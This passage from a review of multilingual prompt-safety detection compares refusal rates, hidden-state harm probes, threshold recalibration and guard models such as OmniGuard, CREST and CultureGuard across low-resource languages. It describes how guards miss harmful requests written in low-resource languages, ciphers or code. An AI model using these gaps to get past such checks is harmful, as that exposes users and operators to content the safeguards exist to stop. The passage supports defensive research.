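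Aziz and colleagues tested whether the models had failed to detect the harm or had detected it and answered anyway. They computed a harm direction from prompts in the ten high-resource languages, using the same method as for the refusal direction, and scored each prompt in a low-resource language by how far its hidden state pointed along that direction. The scores separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, and even the lowest values were well above the 0.5 of random guessing. Harmful prompts therefore usually scored higher than harmless ones, including in languages where the models rarely refused.

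The researchers also built a detector that uses ten directions, instead of one, from the high-resource languages. They adjusted it to each low-resource language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. The last column of the table shows the sum of their counts of harmful prompts flagged by this detector.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, high-resource | Harmful prompts refused, low-resource | Harmful prompts flagged by the detector, low-resource |
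|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 84.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 67.9% |

The most extreme case is Amharic, where Qwen refused 4.4% of the harmful prompts but the detector reading its hidden states flagged 83.6% of them. Aziz and colleagues report average F1 scores of 0.84 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of about 0.70 on this test, so the detector wasn't just flagging everything.

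### Resetting the threshold

Like ShieldGemma in Burmese, a detector that reads hidden states can rank prompts well and still miss most of the harmful ones if its threshold comes from English. In an imaginary example, harmless English prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, both groups form bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer sets the threshold at 2. The table applies that threshold to two imaginary languages, one where all scores are 3 points lower than in English and one where harmful prompts score only 2 on average.

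| Language | Average harmless score | Average harmful score | AUROC | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 4 | 0.998 | 2 | 98% | 2% |
| All scores lower | −3 | 1 | 0.998 | 2 | 16% | 0% |
| All scores lower, new threshold | −3 | 1 | 0.998 | −1 | 98% | 2% |
| Smaller gap | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Smaller gap, new threshold | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 | 84% | 16% |

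If harm scores are all lower by the same amount in a low-resource language than in English, a new threshold fully restores the English performance. But if the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts shrinks, a new threshold can catch more harmful prompts only by causing more false alarms.

Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but still mostly above harmless prompts. The detectors for Qwen and Llama often performed badly with a threshold from the high-resource languages. One or two harmful examples and as many harmless ones from the target language were often enough to fix this, and the researchers recommend one to four of each. With so few examples, keeping the high-resource direction and moving the threshold usually worked better than learning a new direction in the target language.

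So few examples can plausibly be enough when the groups are far apart, because a misplaced threshold then lowers recall less. In the imaginary language where all scores are lower, if the developer sets the threshold halfway between one harmful and one harmless example, it will typically be off by about 0.7. If it is 0.7 too high, recall is still about 90%. In the language with the smaller gap, the same error reduces recall from 84% to 62%.

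Examples from one low-resource language often helped in another. Gemma's average F1 was 0.912 with examples from the test language and 0.908 with examples from a different low-resource language. For Qwen, the figures were 0.843 and 0.792. Low-resource languages therefore seem to share part of the shift in scores.

If a developer also uses the detector to control the model, a badly placed threshold can make the model refuse fewer harmful prompts. Aziz and colleagues added the harm direction to the hidden states when the detector flagged a prompt and removed it otherwise. With 32 examples of each kind, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful low-resource prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, and for harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. But with no examples from the target language, Llama refused only about 24% of harmful prompts, down from 32.5% without any intervention, presumably because the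 detector missed harmful prompts and the method then removed the harm direction from them.

The models sometimes answered harmful prompts that the detector had correctly flagged. The detector had flagged 68% of the harmful prompts that Qwen answered and 6% of those that Gemma answered. A service that blocks flagged prompts directly would avoid this problem because it doesn't rely on the model to refuse.

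### Recognising harm and refusing

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, separated recognition of harm from refusal more directly in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. They used 100 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request and a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. For each language they computed a harm direction from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. They computed a separate direction from the hidden states of answers in which the model refused or complied.

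At layer 11 of the model's 19 layers, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Among the Indian languages, it was 0.95. But the harm direction and the direction for actual refusals were nearly unrelated in every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. A model can thus have much the same signal of harm in Tamil as in English and still refuse at different rates in the two languages.

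The harm signal still influences refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction to the hidden states at every step of the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and 4% of the harmless ones. Adding it at a single step had no lasting effect.

A prompt's language is also hardest to identify in the middle layers. A simple classifier recognised which of the six languages a prompt was in with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at the last layer. The model sends each token through a few of the 128 specialised subnetworks in a layer. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten subnetworks most closely associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language, but at the last layer the overlap was at most two. The researchers suggest that this late divergence may explain why refusals vary between languages.

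Harmful and harmless prompts were still easier to tell apart in English in the model's middle layers. Their average hidden states were 37.4 units apart in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and a probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. A new threshold may not fully correct for this smaller gap, even though the directions are similar. Sarvam-30B also had far more training in these languages than most models, so its results may not carry over to a model with little training in them.

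### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports that less than 10% of the English refusal signal remains for most combinations of model and language. Its researchers compared the average hidden states of harmful and safe prompts in English with those in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. If $r_{en}$ is the difference between the two averages in English and $r_\ell$ the difference in another language, the retained percentage is

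$$R = 100 \times \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}}$$

The table gives the results for literal translations at layer 16. A value of 100% means that harmful and safe prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. A negative value means that harmful prompts score lower than safe ones on average.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
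| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Both this study and the 23-language study take the hidden state at the end of each prompt and subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. One calls the result a refusal direction and the other a harmfulness direction, but this difference in name doesn't explain their conflicting results. Only Kompella and Mahajan computed a direction from actual refusals.

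The difference in measures explains some of the conflict. A small retained percentage doesn't mean a detector would fail, because ranking also depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose the average scores for harmful and harmless prompts are 10 points apart in English and 0.8 apart in Twi, so the retained percentage is 8%. If the Twi scores within each group have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the two averages would still be four standard deviations apart.

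Negative values are harder to explain this way. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B in Amharic and Swahili. In three of these four model-language combinations, harmful prompts scored slightly lower than safe ones on average in the African study, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that they usually scored higher. The two studies used almost the same layer for Qwen (15 and 16), so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the difference.

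The choice of safe prompts is a more likely explanation. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless instructions in every language. The African study took its safe prompts from one dataset for English and from different datasets for the other languages, including a collection of translated sentences for Twi. The measured difference between harmful and safe prompts therefore includes any difference in style or topic between the datasets. Suppose harm raises the score of an Amharic prompt by 2 points, but the style of the safe Amharic dataset raises its scores by 2.2. The study would then find a difference of −0.2, even though harm raised the score.

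The study's figures fit this explanation. The differences between harmful and safe prompts in the African languages were about 30% to 60% as large as in English, but they mostly pointed in other directions. The two groups clearly differed, though the difference may have come from the source of the prompts. Literal and culturally adapted prompts also differed from safe ones in almost the same direction, with cosines of 0.95 or more. But both calculations subtract the same average for safe prompts, which would make the results look alike even if adaptation had changed how the model represented the harm.

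The models may also understand some of these languages too poorly to recognise harm. Native speakers who examined the answers found that Qwen had mistaken Twi for Wolof and replied in French, and that Mistral had produced strings that weren't real Amharic words. Aziz and colleagues didn't test Twi or Hausa, so their results can't rule out that the signal is missing in those two languages.

Yoruba may be another such language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) re-examines an earlier claim that a refusal direction from any safety-trained language works in the others. It describes Yoruba as strongly misaligned and says it is unclear whether other low-resource languages are too. In the 23-language study, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals hardly depended on whether a prompt was harmful.

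### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Another weakness of the 23-language study is that its harmless prompts come from Alpaca, whose ordinary instructions differ from harmful requests in topic and style. A detector may therefore score well without recognising harm. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) tested how much this matters by training linear probes on English hidden states and applying them to nine other languages without further adjustment.

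The easy test used harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and harmless prompts from Alpaca. The hard test used both kinds from XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words. The table shows the AUROC for some of the languages.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
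| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The easy test reproduces the optimistic result, even for Amharic, but in the hard test the probe for Amharic is little better than guessing. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts form bell curves of equal width, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% would catch about 30% of harmful prompts at an AUROC of 0.786, which is Qwen's result in Swahili. For Amharic it would catch about 8%, and a new threshold can't solve this problem.

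Translation may account for part of the drop. XSTest often relies on words with two meanings, such as "kill", and a translation can easily lose the harmless meaning. Balani and Panda translated the prompts with a small model (600 million parameters), then translated them back into English and measured how many short sequences of letters matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same match, but AUROC for Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Poor overall translation quality is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, one wrong word can turn a harmless question into a harmful one while barely changing the match, and native speakers didn't check the labels.

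The hard test also used different harmful prompts and a later layer. Balani and Panda chose each layer by its accuracy in English, so on Qwen they used layer 13 of 28 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. If Qwen resembles Sarvam-30B, its late layers depend more on the language, so the signal from a middle layer might have carried over better. On Aya, the hard test used layer 20 of 32 and the drops were similar, so using a very late layer probably doesn't fully explain them.

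The paper also describes XSTest's 200 harmful prompts as safe requests. This is probably a slip, since XSTest's safe prompts are the other 250, but it adds some doubt about the set-up.

The number of tokens per word may contribute too. For each English word, Qwen needs 8.2 tokens in Telugu and 5.2 in Amharic, which could spread a prompt's meaning over many small pieces. But Hindi needs 5.3 and did far better than Amharic. The study covered only nine languages, too few to separate the effect of tokenization from that of limited training data.

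The 23-language result therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Models can often tell plainly harmful requests from ordinary instructions in low-resource languages, but nobody has shown that their internal signal can separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones in those languages. Kompella and Mahajan did compare similar harmful and harmless requests and found well-aligned directions, but they used a model built for the languages they tested.

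### How OmniGuard chooses a layer

If the middle layers represent meaning similarly across languages, a developer could look for the layer where the representations are most similar and train a detector on it. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) built such a detector in *OMNIGUARD* and also released it under the name MultiGuard.

They first ran English sentences and their translations through Llama 3.3 70B and averaged each sentence's hidden states over its tokens. If $e_i$ is the resulting vector for an English sentence and $l_i$ the one for its translation, a layer's universality score is

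$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(e_i, l_i) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, l_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity between sentences and their translations, and the second is the average similarity between sentences that aren't translations of each other. Subtracting the second corrects for layers that give all sentences similar vectors. A layer with averages of 0.95 and 0.90 scores 0.05, while one with averages of 0.80 and 0.35 scores 0.45 and is much better at matching meanings.

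Layer 57 of 81 had the highest score. The researchers then trained a small neural network on its hidden states to label prompts as harmful or harmless. They started from 2,800 English examples, half of them harmful, translated these into 52 other languages, and encoded them in 20 ciphers, such as one that shifts every letter by one place. They trained on about half of the languages and ciphers and tested on all of them.

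OmniGuard's accuracy depended on the layer it used. Its average across four test sets was 73.4% with layer 57, 68.3% with layer 75, 64.4% with layer 10 and 59.1% with the last layer.

Like a linear probe, OmniGuard reuses the chatbot's own hidden states, so it doesn't need a second language model. In a speed test, its small network took 0.04 seconds, while the fastest guard model, DuoGuard, took 4.85 seconds. This saving depends on OmniGuard using the hidden states of the chatbot that answers the prompt. Otherwise, the service would also have to run a 70-billion-parameter model. Outsiders can't build such a detector for a closed model because they can't access its hidden states.

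### What the 11.57-point gain measures

Verma and colleagues report that OmniGuard was 11.57 percentage points more accurate than the strongest existing guard in multilingual tests. They give exact figures for groups of languages:

| Detector | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
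| Aegis-Guard, stricter version | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| WildGuard | 81.4% | 43.5% | 16.5% |

OmniGuard's 11.57-point lead over PolyGuard is an average over 13 test sets. Much of it comes from ciphers, which PolyGuard wasn't trained to decode. OmniGuard leads by about 6 points in low-resource languages but trails by about as much in high-resource ones. The stricter version of Aegis-Guard comes closer to OmniGuard than PolyGuard does over all 13 sets, averaging about 80.4%, 5 points behind, although it may do well on ciphers partly by flagging text it can't decode.

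Nine of the 13 sets appear to contain almost no harmless prompts. Another classifier in the comparison, which flagged almost nothing, scored at most 0.2% on those nine but 39% to 50% on the other four. Accuracy on the nine sets is therefore just recall. On the other four, PolyGuard averages about 75% and OmniGuard 73%. Those four consist of toxic and ordinary comments rather than requests to a chatbot, so they aren't a good test of false alarms either.

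OmniGuard carried over to languages not in its training data, including Amharic, Zulu and Lao. Its accuracy on unseen languages and ciphers was 81.9%, compared with 75.1% for a version of PolyGuard that the researchers trained further on OmniGuard's training languages. But the prompts in these tests were also mostly harmful.

Verma and colleagues warn that OmniGuard may fail when the underlying model doesn't understand the language. OmniGuard was generally more accurate in languages where Llama could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. In some languages, OmniGuard's accuracy was fairly high even though Llama's accuracy on the reviews was close to chance. The researchers see this as a strength, but a detector that flags unfamiliar text would produce the same result on test sets made up almost entirely of harmful prompts.

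OmniGuard also failed at first on requests hidden in computer code, with an accuracy close to 50%. Fewer than five examples raised that to nearly 100%.

Aziz and colleagues compared their detector with a version of OmniGuard trained on the same data. When both had the same few examples from each low-resource language, their simpler detector did about as well or better, especially on Qwen. A larger classifier therefore doesn't seem necessary for the easy task of separating harmful requests from ordinary instructions.

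### Attention heads in low-resource languages

These studies all used hidden states, which combine the outputs of many attention heads with those of the model's other components. None of them tested a detector that uses attention weights or the outputs of individual heads.

The closest evidence is about refusals. Kompella and Mahajan found that attention in the last layer of Sarvam-30B made refusals less likely. When they halved its output, the model refused 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and only 1 of 35 harmless ones. Changing only the few heads that seemed most responsible had almost no effect. These experiments show that attention affects whether the model refuses, but they don't show whether a detector could use it to recognise harmful Tamil prompts.

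The results on layers suggest a problem for AttentionDefense, which uses only the last layer. In Sarvam-30B, the last layer's hidden states again depended strongly on the prompt's language, and OmniGuard was least accurate when it used the last layer of Llama. Attention weights may behave differently from hidden states, but a developer adapting AttentionDefense to several languages would have good reason to try the middle layers first. AISA could adapt more easily because it ranks heads from all layers by their accuracy on a validation set. If that set included several languages, AISA could choose heads that work in all of them, provided such heads exist.

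## How can a detector be built for a language with little labelled data?

A developer who wants to filter prompts in Sinhala or Wolof can find thousands of labelled prompts in English but few or none in either language. There are four main ways to deal with this.

| Route | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Translate each prompt into English and run an English guard | A translator that runs on every prompt | The translation loses or distorts the harmful part |
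| Translate English training data into the language | A translator, used once | The guard learns from translated English and mostly from English speakers' topics |
| Train on related languages | A multilingual model that already knows the target language | The model has read little or no text in that language |
| Collect data with native speakers | Paid annotators for each language | The cost keeps datasets small |

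A guard that works in a new language may still fail on a new topic, such as a local scam, or on a new way of writing, such as romanised text. Many tests translate the same English prompts into every language, so they vary only the language.

### Translating the prompt first

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) took the first route for 132 languages. It detects the language of a text and sends anything that isn't English to a translation model. A guard model with 3 billion parameters then reads the English version, writes a few sentences of reasoning and gives a verdict. The translation model, mBART-50, originally covered about 50 languages. The researchers trained it further on the other languages and on harmful text, because they suspected that its original training data contained little of either.

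The system was tested on 500 chatbot answers, which Google had translated into the other languages. Because the test used answers rather than prompts, the results are only indirect evidence about detecting harmful prompts.

| Language of the text | Accuracy | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 4% | 1% |
| 132 languages | 70.4% | 35% | 23% |

Flagging every prompt would have given 55% accuracy. Both kinds of error rose so much that a new threshold couldn't restore the English performance.

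Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to translation failures. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its word sequences with those of a reference translation. The average BLEU score was 39.7 for the languages that mBART-50 already covered and 19.1 for the others.

X-Guard's weak translator makes it a poor test of translating prompts into English before classifying them. X-Guard was more accurate in Hindi (85.0% against 72.8%) and Thai (81.0% against 75.0%) than Llama Guard 3, which read the original text. But it was less accurate in Spanish (70.8% against 80.6%) and French (70.4% against 87.2%). French is one of the easier languages to translate into English, so a better translator would probably recover much of the lost accuracy.

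The drop in a guard's score from English prompts to their translations indicates how much a perfect translator could raise the score. If the drop is only a few points, as it was for Qwen3Guard in the Southeast Asian languages, a few translation errors could cancel out the gain.

A translator can also make harmful text sound milder or refuse to translate it. A refusal would at least warn the developer, but a milder translation could get past the guard.

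Translation also adds a delay. The translation model writes the English version one token at a time, and the guard can't classify the whole prompt until the translation is finished. X-Guard's guard adds more delay by writing out its reasoning before the verdict. A developer could remove the reasoning step, but the guard would still need the translation.

One advantage of translating first is that the system can split up a prompt that mixes languages and translate it piece by piece, as X-Guard does. Upadhayay and Behzadan wrote 100 prompts, using five languages, that each place one question between two harmless ones. The middle question was harmful in half of them. X-Guard was 83% accurate on these prompts, and Llama Guard 3 was 62% accurate.

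### How CREST chooses its training languages

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, avoid translating at run time by training a small classifier in 13 languages and relying on it to work in 87 more. They start from XLM-R, a model that learned from unlabelled text in 100 languages, and proceed in five steps:

1. They translate the 315 prompts from Deng and colleagues into all 100 languages.
2. XLM-R reads each prompt, and they average its hidden states over the tokens. Averaging these vectors over all the prompts gives one vector per language.
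3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the 100 vectors into eight clusters. It assigns each language to the nearest of eight centres, moves each centre to the average of its languages, and repeats.
4. They choose one to three languages from each cluster, 13 in total, that they consider high-resource.
5. They translate Aegis 2.0, an English dataset with 30,000 labelled training examples, into the 12 chosen languages other than English. They then fine-tune XLM-R on all 13 versions to label text as safe or unsafe.

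The clusters only partly match the similarities between the languages. Malay is in a cluster with Chinese and Thai, while its close relative Indonesian is grouped with Filipino and Esperanto. Bansal and Mishra used several translation systems, so differences between those systems may have influenced the clusters.

They also label languages as high-resource or low-resource differently from other studies. They train on Swahili and Tamil as high-resource languages but test on Thai as a low-resource one, although Thai has far more text on the web than Tamil.

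### CREST's results on languages left out of training

Bansal and Mishra tested CREST on machine translations of six English test sets into 11 languages that weren't among the 13. The larger version, with 560 million parameters, had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and 84.7 in the other languages.

But four of the six sets contain only harmful prompts, so precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on recall:

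$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}$$

The table therefore averages these four sets separately from the two that also contain harmless prompts.

| Training languages in the cluster | Language tested | F1, harmful prompts only | F1, harmful and harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, German | English (in training) | 88.7 | 81.7 |
| | Afrikaans | 87.2 | 77.6 |
| | Icelandic | 85.9 | 76.2 |
| Spanish | Galician | 88.7 | 80.8 |
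| Russian, Czech, Finnish | Slovenian | 89.8 | 79.4 |
| Hindi, Tamil | Marathi | 89.5 | 78.0 |
| | Sinhala | 87.3 | 77.5 |
| Chinese, Vietnamese | Thai | 90.0 | 74.2 |
| Arabic | Georgian | 88.4 | 78.4 |
| | Pashto | 86.9 | 77.1 |
| Swahili | Hausa | 88.4 | 74.9 |
| Filipino | Javanese | 90.2 | 78.5 |

CREST did about as well on the harmful prompts in the new languages as in English. Its F1 on the mixed sets was 4.1 points lower on average, probably because it flags more harmless prompts in the new languages.

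Thai shows this most clearly. CREST caught more harmful prompts in Thai than in English, but its score on the mixed sets was lowest in Thai. On JailbreakBench, a mixed set where half of the prompts are harmless, CREST's F1 was 78.1 in English and 68.6 in Thai. Flagging every prompt would give 66.7. If CREST caught 90% of the harmful prompts in both languages, it wrongly flagged about 41% of the harmless ones in English and 72% in Thai.

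False alarms are a problem in English too. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, CREST scored 69.8, while flagging every prompt would score 61.5. If CREST caught 90% of the harmful prompts, that score would mean it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

### Do the clusters help?

To test whether training transfers better between related languages, Bansal and Mishra trained one classifier on Hindi, one on Chinese and one on both. They tested each in six languages from the Indian cluster and six from the East and Southeast Asian cluster.

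| Test languages | Training language | F1, all six sets | F1, JailbreakBench | F1, Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | Hindi | 86.3 | 72.4 | 81.3 |
| | Chinese | 82.7 | 71.9 | 79.5 |
| | Both | 87.6 | 69.9 | 80.6 |
| East and Southeast Asian | Hindi | 85.1 | 74.6 | 82.1 |
| | Chinese | 85.8 | 75.2 | 83.1 |
| | Both | 87.4 | 71.8 | 82.2 |

Training on a language from the same cluster helped, but by less than 2 points on the two sets with harmless prompts. Adding the second language raised the overall average but lowered the score on both of those sets. The gain in the average came entirely from the other four sets, where a detector scores higher by flagging more prompts.

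A stronger test would compare CREST's 13 languages with 13 chosen at random. Without that comparison, it isn't clear that using the clusters works better than simply training on many languages.

Training on the target language brought little benefit over training on Hindi. A classifier trained on Assamese scored 84.7 in Assamese, while one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained classifier scored slightly higher than the Sindhi-trained one (86.1 against 85.6). A developer who already has Hindi data may therefore gain little from machine-translating it into a related language, although these scores are averages that also include the four harmful-only sets.

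CREST did much worse on new topics than in new languages. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of harmful questions about local cultures, its F1 of 56.8 implies that it caught 40%, while PolyGuard-Qwen caught 61%. The evidence on new ways of writing is limited to code-mixed prompts. CREST caught about 86% of these, but they were all harmful, so the result doesn't show how often it would wrongly flag harmless ones.

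### How CultureGuard adapts its data

CREST learns from translated English prompts, which may mention American holidays or celebrities. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, tried to make such data more local before translating it. They work at NVIDIA and started from the same English dataset, Aegis 2.0. Their pipeline uses language models in place of human annotators:

1. One model separates texts tied to a particular culture from general ones. A question about how to rob a house is general, while a joke about an ethnic group is cultural.
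2. Another model rewrites the cultural texts in English for the target culture, changing details such as names, food and festivals. Four models then vote on whether each new text is harmful, and the researchers keep it only if the verdict matches the original label.
3. Google Translate translates the texts into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai.
4. The researchers translate each text back into English and run an older English guard on it. They keep the text only if the guard gives it the same label as the original. A language model also removes poor translations.

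They also had a language model write jailbreak prompts in the style of WildTeaming, kept 10,000 of them with answers, and translated these too. The final dataset has 386,661 samples in nine languages, including English. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it, which NVIDIA released as a Nemotron guard model.

The requirement in step 2 removes the examples that would best teach local norms. If a remark is harmless in the United States but a serious insult in India, its label should change when the text is adapted for India, so the pipeline discards it. The surviving texts have local names and settings but the same boundary between safe and unsafe as the English data. Step 4 also tends to remove borderline texts, since a slight change of wording can change how the guard classifies them.

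Cultural adaptation raised the guard's average F1 over eight tests from 81.7 to 82.8, and its F1 on prompts about particular cultures from 93.0 to 94.8. PolyGuard-Qwen scored 95.1 on those prompts without such training, but it probably benefited from being one of the four models that voted on the labels.

The synthetic jailbreaks raised F1 by 3.0 points on test jailbreaks from the same source, but by only 0.5 on PolyGuard's test prompts. The guard seems to have learned mainly the style of the new jailbreaks.

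### The claim to work in over 20 languages

Joshi and colleagues say their guard works in over 20 languages, although they trained it on nine. They tested it on two sets of prompts, each in 17 languages, and the published averages combine the training languages with new ones. The paper also reports averages for the nine training languages, so readers can estimate the scores for the new languages.

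On CultureGuard's own test prompts, the average was 85.0 over 17 languages and 85.2 over the nine. The other eight must therefore have averaged about

$$\frac{17 \times 84.95 - 9 \times 85.15}{8} \approx 84.7$$

The same calculation for PolyGuard's test prompts gives about 78.7, compared with 79.3 in the nine training languages. This assumes both averages come from the same version of the guard, but using an earlier version's scores changes the results by less than a point.

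The guard, trained on nine languages, therefore carries over to 11 new ones with almost no loss. But the new languages are Italian, Korean, Dutch, Czech, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew, Portuguese, Polish, Russian and Swedish, which all have plenty of text on the web, so the result is weak evidence of how the guard would perform in low-resource languages. Abdullahi and colleagues found that CultureGuard did much worse in African languages than in English.

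Training on more languages helped, but the gain was small beyond four. With only English and Hindi, the average over 17 languages was 79.1 on CultureGuard's prompts. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised it to 84.3, and expanding to 12 languages added only one more point.

### Comparing CREST and CultureGuard with PolyGuard

PolyGuard uses a much larger dataset of 1.9 million examples in 17 languages, which combines real conversations with machine translations of WildGuard's data. CREST and CultureGuard both claim to beat a version of PolyGuard, but on different tests, so their scores can't be compared with each other.

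CREST and the smaller PolyGuard perform about equally. On the six English test sets, PolyGuard scores 87.3 and CREST 86.4. In French, Italian, German, Portuguese and Spanish, they are within 1 point of each other. Bansal and Mishra didn't run PolyGuard on the 11 low-resource languages because it doesn't officially support most of them. This leaves no direct comparison in the languages that are CREST's main selling point, even though a guard can work in a language it doesn't officially support, as the larger PolyGuard did in Tagalog.

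CultureGuard averages 84.2 over eight tests, compared with 83.1 for PolyGuard-Qwen. Each guard scores higher than the other on its own developers' prompts. CultureGuard leads by 85.2 to 84.9 on its own set, and PolyGuard leads by 84.7 to 79.3 on PolyGuard's set.

CultureGuard also leads on MultiJail (the prompts from Deng and colleagues), XSafety and Aya Red-teaming. Outside English, its recall and F1 on these sets are related exactly as they would be if every prompt were harmful, so the sets can't be used to measure false alarms. Its recall is about 2 to 3 points higher than PolyGuard's on each set, which may mean that it recognises more harm or just that it flags more prompts.

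People wrote the Aya Red-teaming prompts separately in each language, so they provide some evidence of how well a detector handles new ways of writing. CultureGuard was trained on machine-translated text but caught 95% of these prompts in Hindi and 94% in Arabic.

### Starting from local scenarios

The most direct way to cover local topics is to start from local scenarios. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *AFRIGUARD* for Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. They drew up ten categories of harm with advice from two experts on AI ethics and governance in Africa. They then had Grok 3, a general language model, write about 500 scenarios for each language, set in a country where people speak it. Three native speakers checked that each scenario was plausible and true to local life.

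For each scenario, Grok 3 wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts in English. In one scenario, criminals pose as aid organisations for refugees in the Congolese city of Goma. A harmless prompt asks how to register a charity there, while a harmful one asks for a fraudulent fundraising e-mail. Native speakers corrected Google Translate's translations of the prompts into the African languages.

Unlike CultureGuard's data, scenarios like this give a guard examples of local harms that weren't adapted from English. The harmless prompts share the harmful ones' setting, so a classifier can't succeed just by recognising the name of a city or charity. It might still learn other shortcuts, such as sentence form, since the harmless prompt in the Goma example is a question and the harmful one is a command.

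Scenario quality depended on Grok 3's knowledge of the country. Annotators rated at least 98% of the scenarios as plausible for nine of the languages, but only 85% for Wolof, whose scenarios are set in Senegal.

The prompts may also be easier to classify than real ones. All three annotators agreed on whether a prompt was harmful in 98.8% of cases, and in every case for Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Annotators agreed only moderately on WildGuard's test set. Azime and colleagues had asked annotators to review their labels in languages where agreement was low, which explains part of the difference. But real users often write prompts whose purpose is unclear, and this dataset seems to contain few of them.

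### What AfriGuard trains

Azime and colleagues used the data to train three separate kinds of model:

- **A prompt classifier**, which is an input-side detector. It has 270 million parameters and starts from AfroXLMR, a version of XLM-R adapted to African languages.
- **A refusal detector**, which reads a chat model's answer and decides whether it is a refusal.
- **Chat models** that learned from examples when to refuse and when to help.

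The prompt classifier also learned from a larger set of English prompts about 40 countries, and people hadn't checked those prompts. Azime and colleagues describe it as competitive with models up to 30 times larger. The model of that size in their comparison, ShieldGemma 9B, averaged an F1 of only 53.1 in the African languages. F1 here is a weighted average over the harmful and harmless classes, so random guessing would score about 50. A much more demanding comparison is AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general model adapted to African languages, which scored 90.6 when asked to classify the prompts.

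The test prompts come from scenarios that weren't in the training data, but they cover the same ten languages and ten categories of harm, and the same model wrote them. The test therefore doesn't show whether the classifier would work on a new language, a new kind of harm or prompts that people wrote.

Training a chat model to refuse can also improve its ability to classify prompts. The small model Tiny Aya Earth improved from 75.5 to 86.8 at labelling prompts in the African languages after training on prompts and suitable answers, without any safety labels. This might help a service that has no separate guard.

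### Matching the route to the language

Training on related languages takes little effort when a multilingual model was already trained on text in the target language, as XLM-R was for Galician and Marathi. XLM-R's 100 languages include only four of AfriGuard's ten (Amharic, Hausa, Oromo and Swahili), so CREST's results are no evidence that this method would work in Wolof or Twi. One web collection that Azime and colleagues consulted has 2,400 megabytes of text in Swahili, 25 in Twi and 5 in Wolof. Machine translation is also likely to be less reliable for languages with so little text, whether a developer translates prompts or training data.

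Native speakers can supply the missing labelled data, but this takes a lot of labour. AfriGuard needed 30 annotators and 10 coordinators to produce about 2,000 prompts per language, while CultureGuard's automatic pipeline produced about 43,000 samples per language.

A developer who can afford only a few native speakers doesn't have to build a whole training set, because Aziz and colleagues found that a few labelled prompts can be enough to correct a badly placed threshold. Native speakers could also write examples in the forms people type, since BanglaShield needed romanised training text to work on romanised prompts. Harmless prompts about sensitive local subjects would be especially useful, because CREST's scores suggest that false alarms increase in new languages even when recall doesn't drop.

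## Do detectors hold when a template is written in a low-resource language?

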